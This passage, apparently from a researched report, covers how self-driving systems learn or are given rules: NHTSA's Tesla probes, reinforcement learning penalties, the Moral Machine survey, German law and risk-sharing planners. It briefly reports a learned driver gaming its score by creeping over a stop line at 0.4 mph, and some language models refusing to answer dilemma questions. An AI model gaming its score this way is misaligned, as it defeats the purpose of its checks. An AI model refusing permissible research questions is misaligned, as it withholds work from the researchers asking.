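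Tesla complained that answering three large NHTSA requests at once was "unduly burdensome", and NHTSA moved the deadline for some answers from 19 January to 23 February. The agency granted more partial extensions in February and March, the latest in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) of 20 March. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, when Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) described it in early September. NHTSA had not ordered a recall by then.

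In October 2026 NHTSA began to assess a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and four alleged incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026). If a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, Tesla cannot answer such a complaint by pointing to the driver's duty to supervise.

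### Correcting a learned driver

Developers can change what a network copies by changing the recordings. In the stop-sign example, they could delete the 80 rolling stops or count each full stop five times. With the second method, the 20 full stops would count as 100, and the network would give stopping a probability of 100/180, or 56%. A car that took the most likely action would now stop. But the developers need a written definition of a full stop to sort the clips. The drivers who stopped may also have had a reason other than the sign. If many of them had seen a police car, the network might learn to stop only for the police. Selecting data makes lawful driving more likely but doesn't guarantee it at a new junction.

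Reinforcement learning lets the network try actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts it according to a score. Developers can subtract a penalty for each violation, so that the network learns from the results of its own driving. They often add a second penalty for departing from the driving that the network first copied, as Dagda and colleagues did, because a network trained only to avoid violations might stand still or drive strangely. For a single choice such as this one, the best policy under both penalties has a simple form:

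odds of rolling = odds among human drivers × *e*<sup>−*c*/*β*</sup>

where *c* is the penalty for rolling and *β* measures how strongly training holds the network to human driving. At a junction where 80% of drivers roll, the human odds are 4 to 1. If *c* is three times *β*, the odds fall to about 0.2 to 1, and the probability of rolling drops from 80% to 17%. At a junction where 99% of drivers roll, the same penalty only brings the probability down to 83%. A penalty that cures an ordinary bad habit can therefore leave the strongest ones in place, and no finite penalty brings the probability to zero.

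Reinforcement learning also depends on how the score defines a violation. If the score counts any speed below 0.5 mph as a stop, the network may learn to creep across the stop line at 0.4 mph.

A hand-written limit can rule out an action. For example, it can require the car to stop completely before every stop line, whatever the network outputs. Engineers can prove that such a limit always holds in a model of the car, but not that the car will detect the sign. Some have built filters that check a learned planner's output against formal rules. The limit can also put the network in an unfamiliar situation. A network trained on few full stops may not set off again at the right time, and other drivers may take the car's turn while it waits.

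### Reading rules off recorded driving

Some researchers instead infer rules from recordings of people's conduct. In inverse constraint learning, they assume that the people had a known goal, such as a short journey, and look for options that would have served that goal well but that the people never took.

Suppose drivers can reach a station in two minutes by a bus lane, three by the main road or four by a side street. A common model makes the probability of each route proportional to *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, where *t* is the time in minutes. If every route were open, about 67% of drivers would use the bus lane, and the chance that ten drivers would all avoid it is about 1 in 56,000. The recordings are far more likely if a rule forbids using the lane, so the method adds that rule.

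The method cannot establish why the drivers kept out of the lane. The law may reserve it for buses, or roadworks may have closed it that morning. The result also depends on the goal the drivers are assumed to have, since drivers in no hurry might have preferred the main road anyway. And the method misses rules that drivers often break. If four of the ten had used the lane, a strict version of the method would find no restriction. It would infer from the 80 drivers who rolled through the stop sign that nobody has to stop.

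Language models offer another way to get rules from recordings. *SVBRD-LLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,500 hours of traffic video from the area where Waymo runs its taxis. Software tracked each vehicle and calculated its speed, acceleration and lane changes. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the paths of vehicles already labelled as automated or human-driven and asked it for rules to tell the two apart. It proposed 26. After testing them on other vehicles and having the model revise the ones that failed, the researchers kept 20, mostly about smooth motion, caution and lane discipline.

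With these rules the system classified 90.0% of vehicles correctly and identified 98.0% of the automated ones. Its F1 score, which combines the latter figure with the share of its "automated" labels that were correct, was 93.3%. These figures imply that about 70% of the test vehicles were automated and that the system misclassified roughly three in ten human drivers as automated. This is a fair result for rules that a person can read, though weaker than the 90% accuracy suggests.

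The rules describe how Waymo's cars drive, and a rule scores well in the test only if it distinguishes them from other cars. If Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses more often than people do, "passes stopped school buses" would be a good rule by this standard. The traffic lights' colour was also hard to see in the video, so Li and colleagues inferred it from the traffic. They took a light to be green when the leading vehicle crossed the stop line at speed, counting several vehicles over a short period as votes. If enough drivers ran a red light, it would be recorded as green, and rules drawn from that data could not be used to identify those drivers as offenders.

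A rule of this kind becomes a standard only when someone with authority adopts it. Adopting it can be reasonable where the law refers to ordinary conduct, as it does in requiring "due care". It is not reasonable for stop signs, because the law requires drivers to stop even if many of them don't.

### What recordings contain that no code does

The best argument for learning from human drivers is that much of good driving has never been written down. For merging, for example, a cautious engineer might require a two-second gap in front of the car and another behind it. At 30 mph, including the length of the car, that comes to about 58 metres, and a space that long may never appear in heavy traffic. People merge anyway by signalling and edging across, and the driver behind slows to let them in. The gap opens because the car has started to move, so a car that waits for the gap first may sit at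 the end of the slip road until the traffic thins out.

To write a rule for this exchange, engineers would have to specify how far to edge, what counts as the other driver agreeing and when to give up. The answers differ between cities and between a lorry and a small car. A large collection of recordings contains thousands of successful merges with these details. It also contains courtesies that no traffic code lists in full, such as leaving a side road clear in a queue or waiting while somebody finishes parking. A car without these habits could obey every law and still be a nuisance, and drivers behind it might take risks to get past.

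Those recordings also contain many violations. A driver who slows to let someone merge may have been well over the speed limit a moment earlier, and a network trained on the clip learns both behaviors. Developers have to tell the network to copy the courtesy but not the speeding. For speeding, at least, they can use the legal limit to identify what not to copy.

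## Who should be spared: the Moral Machine survey and Germany's ethics rules

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no cases in which a driver chose whom to hit, so a network trained on them cannot learn what people would want a car to do in such a case. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere asked people instead, through a website called the Moral Machine. A second team used the answers to build a system that decides by vote, the clearest attempt so far to learn a car's ethics from data. In Germany, an ethics commission and later the parliament adopted rules that forbid cars from acting on several of the preferences the survey found.

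### What people chose on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that it collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to their manuscript.

Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

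The scenarios varied nine factors. Visitors answered 13 scenarios per session: two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of characters, plus one that was entirely random. In the 12 focused scenarios, the site also randomized the other three factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether a group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these varied independently, the researchers could estimate each factor's effect separately.

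For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared characters with one attribute than characters with the opposite one. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Since sparing one group meant letting the other die, the young survived about three times in four. Respondents also had very strong preferences for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. They moderately favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly than they spared the young.

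About 493,000 participants also filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any of them.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they formed three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its respondents favoured the young, women, the fit and people of high status more strongly than respondents elsewhere did, but had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

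The respondents were people who happened to find the site and wanted to play, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what a society wants. They defend the survey by noting that its clusters of countries resemble cultural groupings from earlier research. Countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. These patterns are good evidence that people were not clicking at random, but much weaker evidence that the respondents in any one country resembled its population, especially since some countries had barely a hundred respondents.

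### Approving of a car but not buying it

Three of the survey's designers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already found that people judge a car differently when they might have to ride in it. Their paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) describes six online studies of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only about 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

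Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the last study, they rated how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 21 if the government required cars to minimize deaths even by sacrificing their passengers, and 59 if it did not. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a requirement might increase deaths overall if it kept people in ordinary cars, which crash more often.

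These results also make it unclear which preference a car should learn. A car trained on what people buy would protect its passengers, while one trained on their moral judgements would sometimes sacrifice them. Moral Machine respondents answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?", which invites a moral judgement, and their answers had no consequences for them.

### From answers to a vote

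Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used an earlier set of Moral Machine data with about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people. They proposed using their system only when a crash is unavoidable and the law does not settle what to do.

They first collected the choices and then fitted a model to each person's. The model describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men die, and gives each number a weight. The outcome's score for that voter is

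*U* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>23</sub>*x*<sub>23</sub>

where the *x* values describe the outcome and the *β* values are the voter's weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model predicts only a probability that the voter will prefer outcome *a* to outcome *b*:

*P*(*a* over *b*) = Φ(*U*<sub>*a*</sub> − *U*<sub>*b*</sub>)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the scores are equal and about 84% when *a*'s score is higher by 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

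A car has no time to run 1.3 million models just before a crash, so the third step averages everyone's weights in advance. In the fourth step, the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for a model of this type, most common voting rules would accept that outcome if applied to the averaged model. The "vote" is therefore a weighted sum, much like the cost function in an ordinary planner, except that the public supplied the weights.

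Averaging can still let one voter with a strong preference overrule a majority. Suppose a car must kill either one child or two elderly people. Two voters give every death a score of −1, so they would save the two elderly people. A third gives −1 for an elderly person and −6 for a child. The average score is about −2.7 for the child's death and −2 for the two elderly deaths together, so the car spares the child, although two of the three voters wanted the opposite.

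Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote of the individual models, the two picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only how often averaging changes the winner, not whether the individual models described the voters correctly or whether the choices were right. The average voter had made about 14 choices, too few to determine a model's 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten weights, 30 choices per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time. The researchers expect many individual errors to cancel in the average, and they cite later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

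Averaging people's answers may cancel out their errors, but it can also cancel out real disagreements. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would sacrifice pedestrians before passengers and the other would do the reverse. If their preferences are equally strong, averaging them gives equal weight to both groups, which is neither person's view.

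Some researchers have therefore kept the voters separate. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country and found that it did not blend their views in rough proportion. It also tested giving each country its own model and letting the models vote, using rules that share influence over a series of decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters, each approving the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that suit it best. Sharing influence over time works well for a committee that meets every month, but in crashes it could mean that a car spares a child over two elderly people on Monday and does the opposite on Tuesday. That would be fair to the voters but hard to justify to the victims' families.

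### Where the majority and German law disagree

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating a traffic risk must also not sacrifice people who do not.

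The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 made part of this binding. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first national framework for level-four vehicles, which drive themselves within set limits without a person having to take over. Under section 1e, such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can only choose between kinds of damage, it must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever it does, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples.

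The following table compares the survey's nine factors with these rules.

| Factor | What respondents tended to prefer | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Species | People over pets (strong) | Same preference |
| Number | More lives over fewer (strong) | Commission leaves room for it; act has no explicit rule |
| Age | Young over old (strong) | Forbidden |
| Legality | Legal over illegal crossing (moderate) | No explicit rule |
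| Social status | Higher over lower | Forbidden |
| Fitness | Fit over overweight | Forbidden |
| Sex | Women over men | Forbidden |
| Role | Pedestrians over passengers (weak) | Commission protects people who did not create the risk |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving (weak) | No explicit rule |

The survey's respondents and Germany's rules conflict directly over age, status, fitness and sex, but respondents felt very strongly only about age. Awad and colleagues expect a backlash the first time a car following a rule that ignores age sacrifices children. The commission's protection of uninvolved people also conflicts with respondents' preferences. A car may not swerve into one bystander to save three people on board, though most respondents would probably have spared the three.

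The law is less clear about whether a vehicle may weigh the number of people at risk. The law firm CMS says in its guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, that the act does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

The government explained in its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), that the provision follows the commission's findings and that any rule on dilemmas must respect the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. That guarantee may also limit rules based on the number of lives saved. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state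 would have been using the innocent people on board as a means of saving others. A law requiring cars to hit one person instead of five might face a similar challenge, although the two situations differ.

In its current form, the voting system would break German law. Noothigattu and colleagues intended it for cases that the law leaves open. The German provision leaves the choice open but rules out certain reasons for it, including age, which the vote would still take into account. To comply, the engineers would have to give all 18 types of human character in the survey the same weight, whatever the voters thought. The vote could then still favour people over pets, and probably larger groups over smaller ones.

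Engineers cannot comply with Germany's ethics rules simply by making the car unable to tell a child from an adult, because German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. The car therefore has to take age into account in ordinary driving and ignore it once harm to somebody is unavoidable.

In a system with separate stages, an inspector could test this by simulating the same crash twice, swapping the labels "child" and "elderly person" the second time, and checking that the planner picks the same path. An end-to-end network may have no such labels. The inspector would then have to alter the images, and could not easily tell whether the car reacted to a person's age or to a smaller body that was harder to see.

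The act also covers milder conflicts. If a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a safe state, normally by stopping, and suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry would suggest crossing a solid line to pass it. The car must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, but this protects them only if the car can detect the danger. The Waymo car in Austin apparently failed to do so when it accepted a wrong answer about a school bus.

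### Objections to asking the public

Many engineers think these dilemmas are too rare to matter. A car that keeps a safe speed and brakes early will almost never have to choose between victims, so better brakes and sensors would save more lives than any rule about whom to hit. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They add that people need to agree on a rule in advance, however rare the cases are. This is partly right, because the software will do something in such a crash whether or not anyone has planned for it. But rarity is a good reason to spend most of the effort elsewhere, and a simple rule such as "brake hard and stay in lane" may be enough.

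The survey also told people exactly who would die. Real cars have only estimates, and these can reverse the answer. Suppose that braking in lane carries a 30% risk of killing two pedestrians, and that swerving into a wall carries an 80% risk of killing the one passenger. Someone told only that either two people or one will die would probably swerve. But braking leads to 0.6 expected deaths and swerving to 0.8, so the same wish to save lives now favours braking. Awad and colleagues concede that certainty was unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the survey manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among their system's limitations.​

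A planner therefore could not use the survey's answers directly, even if everyone accepted them. Because of this, some researchers instead study how a car should distribute the smaller risks of everyday traffic.

The most serious objection to basing a vehicle's choices on the Moral Machine survey is that a preference can be common and still be wrong. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women have poorer health and survival prospects. A system that learned from these answers would reproduce existing inequalities when deciding whom to spare.

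Awad and colleagues argue that governments should at least know what the public thinks, because people won't buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they reject. They do not claim that the majority should decide. Their argument is a good reason to run a survey, which a government could use to prepare its explanation of an unpopular rule, but it does not justify using the answers as weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues need a stronger defence, because their system uses people's survey answers to decide whom a car should spare. They argue that philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car needs some answer. They also quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. But averaging removes only mistakes that differ from person to person. If most people share a bias towards executives over homeless people,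 the average will contain it.

### The same dilemmas put to language models

More recently, researchers have given Moral Machine dilemmas to language models, which some developers now use in driving systems. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well these models simulate human behaviour, presents such dilemmas in words. The instructions tell the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website. In one question, the car can kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or hit a barrier and kill its passengers, a woman and two elderly people. The human answers, grouped by country, come from the roughly 493,000 participants in the original survey who gave information about themselves.

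In initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), some models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. The researchers also caution that safety training has already influenced commercial models such as GPT-4o. An answer from such a model may therefore reflect its developer's policy as well as the human writing it learned from. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines how the answer can also depend on whom the model is told to imitate.

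*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come closer to human preferences. The remaining distance follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces it by about the same proportion. Larger models may better model how people reason about these cases. They may also have memorized more of what people have written about the survey, whose results have been public since 2018.

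Comparing a model's choices with the Moral Machine results measures how closely they match the choices of people who visited one website. The survey's factors included age and social status, so a model can improve its score by favouring the young and the well-off as much as those visitors did. A model that gave every human life the same weight, as German law requires of a car, would score worse.

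## Sharing risk among road users: a planner built on ethical principles

Cars rarely have to choose whom to hit, but they choose how much room to leave other people many times on every trip. A car that gives a cyclist more room reduces the danger to her but takes some of it on itself. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which an autonomous car drives between a small car and a truck. Moving towards the small car protects the autonomous car's passengers, who would fare worse in a crash with the truck, but it puts the people in the small car at more risk. Almost every such trip ends without a crash, but over millions of trips the choice affects who gets hurt more often.

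### How the planner works

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes such choices by formula. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every nearby road user. It rejects paths that are too dangerous, if there are safer ones, and follows the remaining path that the formula scores best.

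A person's risk is the probability of a collision, *p*, times the harm it would do, *H*. To get *p*, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. When road user A collides with road user B, that change is

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + *v*<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos *α*)

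where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they meet, and the masses determine how much of it each absorbs. A second formula converts the result into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*c*<sub>0</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>)

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients *c* from American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. *H* is roughly the probability of a serious injury or worse, and *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts it for the point of impact. The planner sets each person's risk, *R*, to the highest value of *p* × *H* along a path.

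It then combines everyone's risks into one cost:

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

| Term | Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|---|
| *J*<sub>B</sub> | Least total risk | The average of everyone's risk |
| *J*<sub>E</sub> | Equality | The average difference between two people's risks |
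| *J*<sub>M</sub> | Priority for the worst-off | The greatest harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1 |
| *J*<sub>R</sub> | Responsibility | The sum of each person's risk times their responsibility *r*, from 0 to just under 1 |

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risks faced by people who create danger. Road users can bear responsibility because they break a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision, as the driver behind usually does in a rear-end crash. To detect rule-breaking, the planner uses reachability analysis to find everywhere a person could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person bears some responsibility for it.

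*J*<sub>R</sub> has the same weight as *J*<sub>B</sub> so that the planner never favors a trajectory because it endangers a responsible person. But the published formula for *J*<sub>B</sub> divides by the number of road users, and the one for *J*<sub>R</sub> does not. With five road users, each person's risk counts for 0.2 in *J*<sub>B</sub>. The risk to a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.5 would then have a net weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so these two terms would favor trajectories that raise her risk. The software presumably divides both terms, but a reviewer would need to check this.

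The fifth principle is a ceiling on acceptable risk. The planner may exceed it only when every available path does. In one example from Geisslinger and colleagues, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the ceiling, so the car stays behind. When at least one path meets all the requirements, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and lost time to *J*<sub>risk</sub>. Otherwise it uses only *J*<sub>risk</sub>.

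### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car can take path 1, which passes close to a cyclist, or path 2, which leads away from her and towards a bridge pillar. The risks below are much higher than in normal driving, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.008 |
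| Difference | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The principle of least total risk favours path 1, because path 2 lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.004 but raises the passenger's by 0.007. Protecting whoever is at greatest risk favours path 2, and so does equality. Better risk estimates would not settle which principle to follow, so whoever sets the principles' weights is making an ethical choice.

With only the total-risk and equality terms, equally weighted, the sum is 0.0055 + 0.009 = 0.0145 for path 1 and 0.007 + 0.002 = 0.009 for path 2. The car takes path 2, which has the lower total and gives the cyclist more room. It would pass her closely only if total risk had more than about 4.7 times the weight of equality. A risk ceiling of 0.009 would rule out path 1 whatever the weights.

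The planner's own term for the worst-off can favour the other path, because it depends only on how bad a collision would be, not on how likely it is. Suppose a collision would do the cyclist a harm of 0.5 on either path, while hitting the pillar would do the passenger a harm of 0.8. The term favours path 1, where the greatest harm is 0.5, even though the chance of hitting the pillar is only 1%.

The worst-off term is also on a different scale from the others, since a harm of 0.8 is a hundred times a risk of 0.008. If all three terms have equal weights and *γ* is 1, the worst-off term overwhelms the other two and the car takes path 1. Raising *γ* shrinks the term, and the car takes path 2 once *γ* is above about 23. The planner's ethics therefore depend on *γ* as well as the weights.

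### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing planners. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others are dangerous situations designed by hand. The scenarios include city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimized only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They weighted the ethical principles equally but left responsibility out of the evaluation because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

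Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk produced lower values than the standard one for every group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same or slightly higher, but it lowered the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, by more than it added to the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the highest risks, because collisions injure them more severely.

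These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers measured success with the same risk estimates that the planner was designed to reduce. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in those, pedestrians and cyclists seem to have suffered similar harm with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but there is still little evidence that the planner would reduce actual injuries to cyclists.

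### Weights, harm estimates and heavy vehicles

Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to agree on the weights, and do not recommend values themselves. They propose user studies and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose different settings. Individual settings seem hard to defend, because the person choosing would be inside the car and much of the risk would fall on people outside it. Bonnefon and colleagues had already found that people who approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers would rather buy ones that don't.

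In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and three colleagues argue that developers should write down a car's ethical goals, draw them from society's values and revise them repeatedly. A planner with written weights makes this possible, because somebody who thinks cyclists get too little room can ask for a particular weight to be changed. A network trained on human driving also trades the cyclist's risk against the passenger's, but nobody has written down how much weight it gives to each.

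The harm estimates involve ethical choices too. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability, so a crash certain to kill and one certain to cause a serious but survivable injury both score about 1. They also excluded age, in line with the ethics committees' rules. Older people are more easily hurt, so the model probably underestimates their risk. The researchers also made the model treat impacts on the two sides of a car alike, because American crash data could have biased it against front-seat passengers.

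The biggest gap is that the probabilities account for uncertainty about where people will go but not about whether the sensors have detected them.

Whether a larger vehicle gains or loses depends on the planner in the cars around it. If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg SUV meet head-on at a combined 100 km/h, the formula gives the car a speed change of 62.5 km/h and the SUV 37.5 km/h. A selfish planner in the car would therefore keep well away from the SUV, so the SUV's passengers would get more room as well as a smaller speed change in a crash. In the ethical planner's total-risk term, the SUV's lower risk roughly offsets the car's higher risk. The responsibility term then counts against the SUV because of its mass, so the planner would leave it slightly less room. Nobody has tested the size of this effect, because the simulations left responsibility out.

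In this model, the SUV's extra weight makes little difference to a cyclist. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, their speed changes by 94% of the impact speed in a collision with the car and 97% in one with the SUV. The model leaves out bonnet height, which also affects how badly a vehicle injures people.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner has the car's intended path and may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has barely seen the car and doesn't know what it will do next.

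They say the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party and in how uncertain each party is about the other. The first criticism seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives very different values for a cyclist and a car's passenger, but the second is fair. They also mention a published comment that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other, as when least total risk and equality favor different paths past the cyclist.

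In their own planner, the car also estimates how uncertain other road users are about its movements, and minimizes the average of its own risk and theirs. They tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with a car that considered only its own perspective, this car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only the others' perspectives had the worst overall result, because it took on much more risk itself without consistently making the others much safer than the planner that averaged the risks did.

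The balanced car also drove more considerately. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, whereas in real traffic a driver who sees the car hesitate might speed up or wave it in.

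### Training a network on the same principles

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and three of the same principles (total risk, equality and the worst-off) to train a network by reinforcement learning in traffic recorded by Waymo. The network earned rewards for progress, speed and smoothness, and training kept its ethical cost below a limit by solving

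max<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*λ* ≥ 0</sub> [*J*(*π*) − *λ*(*D*(*π*) − *η*)]

Here *π* is the network's way of driving, *J* its total reward, *D* its total ethical cost and *η* the limit on that cost. Training raises the penalty *λ* while the cost is above the limit and lowers *λ* when the cost falls below it. Developers therefore choose how much ethical cost to tolerate, and training determines how heavily that cost counts against progress. Developers still have to weight the three principles against one another.

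The ethical cost was close to zero at almost every moment, so the network had few chances to learn from it. Li and Okhrin therefore trained the network more often on the rare dangerous moments. They report less ethical risk than with other methods and no loss of driving performance, but again they measured success by something close to what they had trained the network to reduce. The network also does not calculate the principles while it drives. An inspector can read the weights that the developers used in training, but has to test the car to see whether it follows them.

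### Reasons that a risk formula leaves out

People expect a car to consider more than risk, comfort and travel time. Suryana and colleagues interviewed specialists, who gave 13 kinds of reasons for how a car should behave. Some of these, such as appearing courteous or adapting to local habits of giving way, are harder to fit into a cost function than efficiency or protecting vulnerable people. One specialist wanted smoother driving to reduce emissions, and another wanted cars to avoid harming animals.

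The specialists also cited safety to support opposite actions when they discussed the car stuck behind a cyclist. Some said staying back was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre. Others thought overtaking was safer because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it and a cyclist may find being followed stressful. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead would miss most of those effects. The only specialist who said outright that the car should stay behind was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles.

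These interviews can help developers notice a missing consideration, but developers cannot use them to set the weights, because the specialists often gave several reasons at once without ranking them.

### Arguing that a design matches a declared ethical position

Menon and Alexander want developers to state which ethical position a vehicle follows and argue, in a document others can examine, that its design reflects that position. They call the document an assurance case, a form of safety case that breaks a main claim into smaller ones.

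They start from a British legal requirement to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Several designs may meet it while exposing different people to danger. For example, more sensitive object detection makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake for something that isn't there, which may cause a collision. Developers have to choose between such designs, and normally nobody records the ethical reason for the choice.

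To make these choices explicit, Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which prioritizes reducing a certain kind of risk. One concentrates on the most likely accidents, another on the most severe, and another on harm to a particular group such as children. Two concern fairness. Suppose human drivers expose cyclists to 10 units of risk and passengers to 4, and engineers can remove 6 units in total. Under "fairness in improvement", each group gets the same reduction, which leaves cyclists with 7 and passengers with 1. Under "fairness in outcome", engineers reduce the highest risk first, which leaves both groups with 4 and the total risk the same as before, at 8.

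A developer who declared the second position for a planner like that of Geisslinger and colleagues would have to support five main claims:

- The engineers followed a professional code of conduct.
- The developer has stated the ethical position clearly, and it complies with the law and social norms where the car will drive.
- The position has led to specific design requirements, such as a weight for equality and a standard for detecting cyclists.
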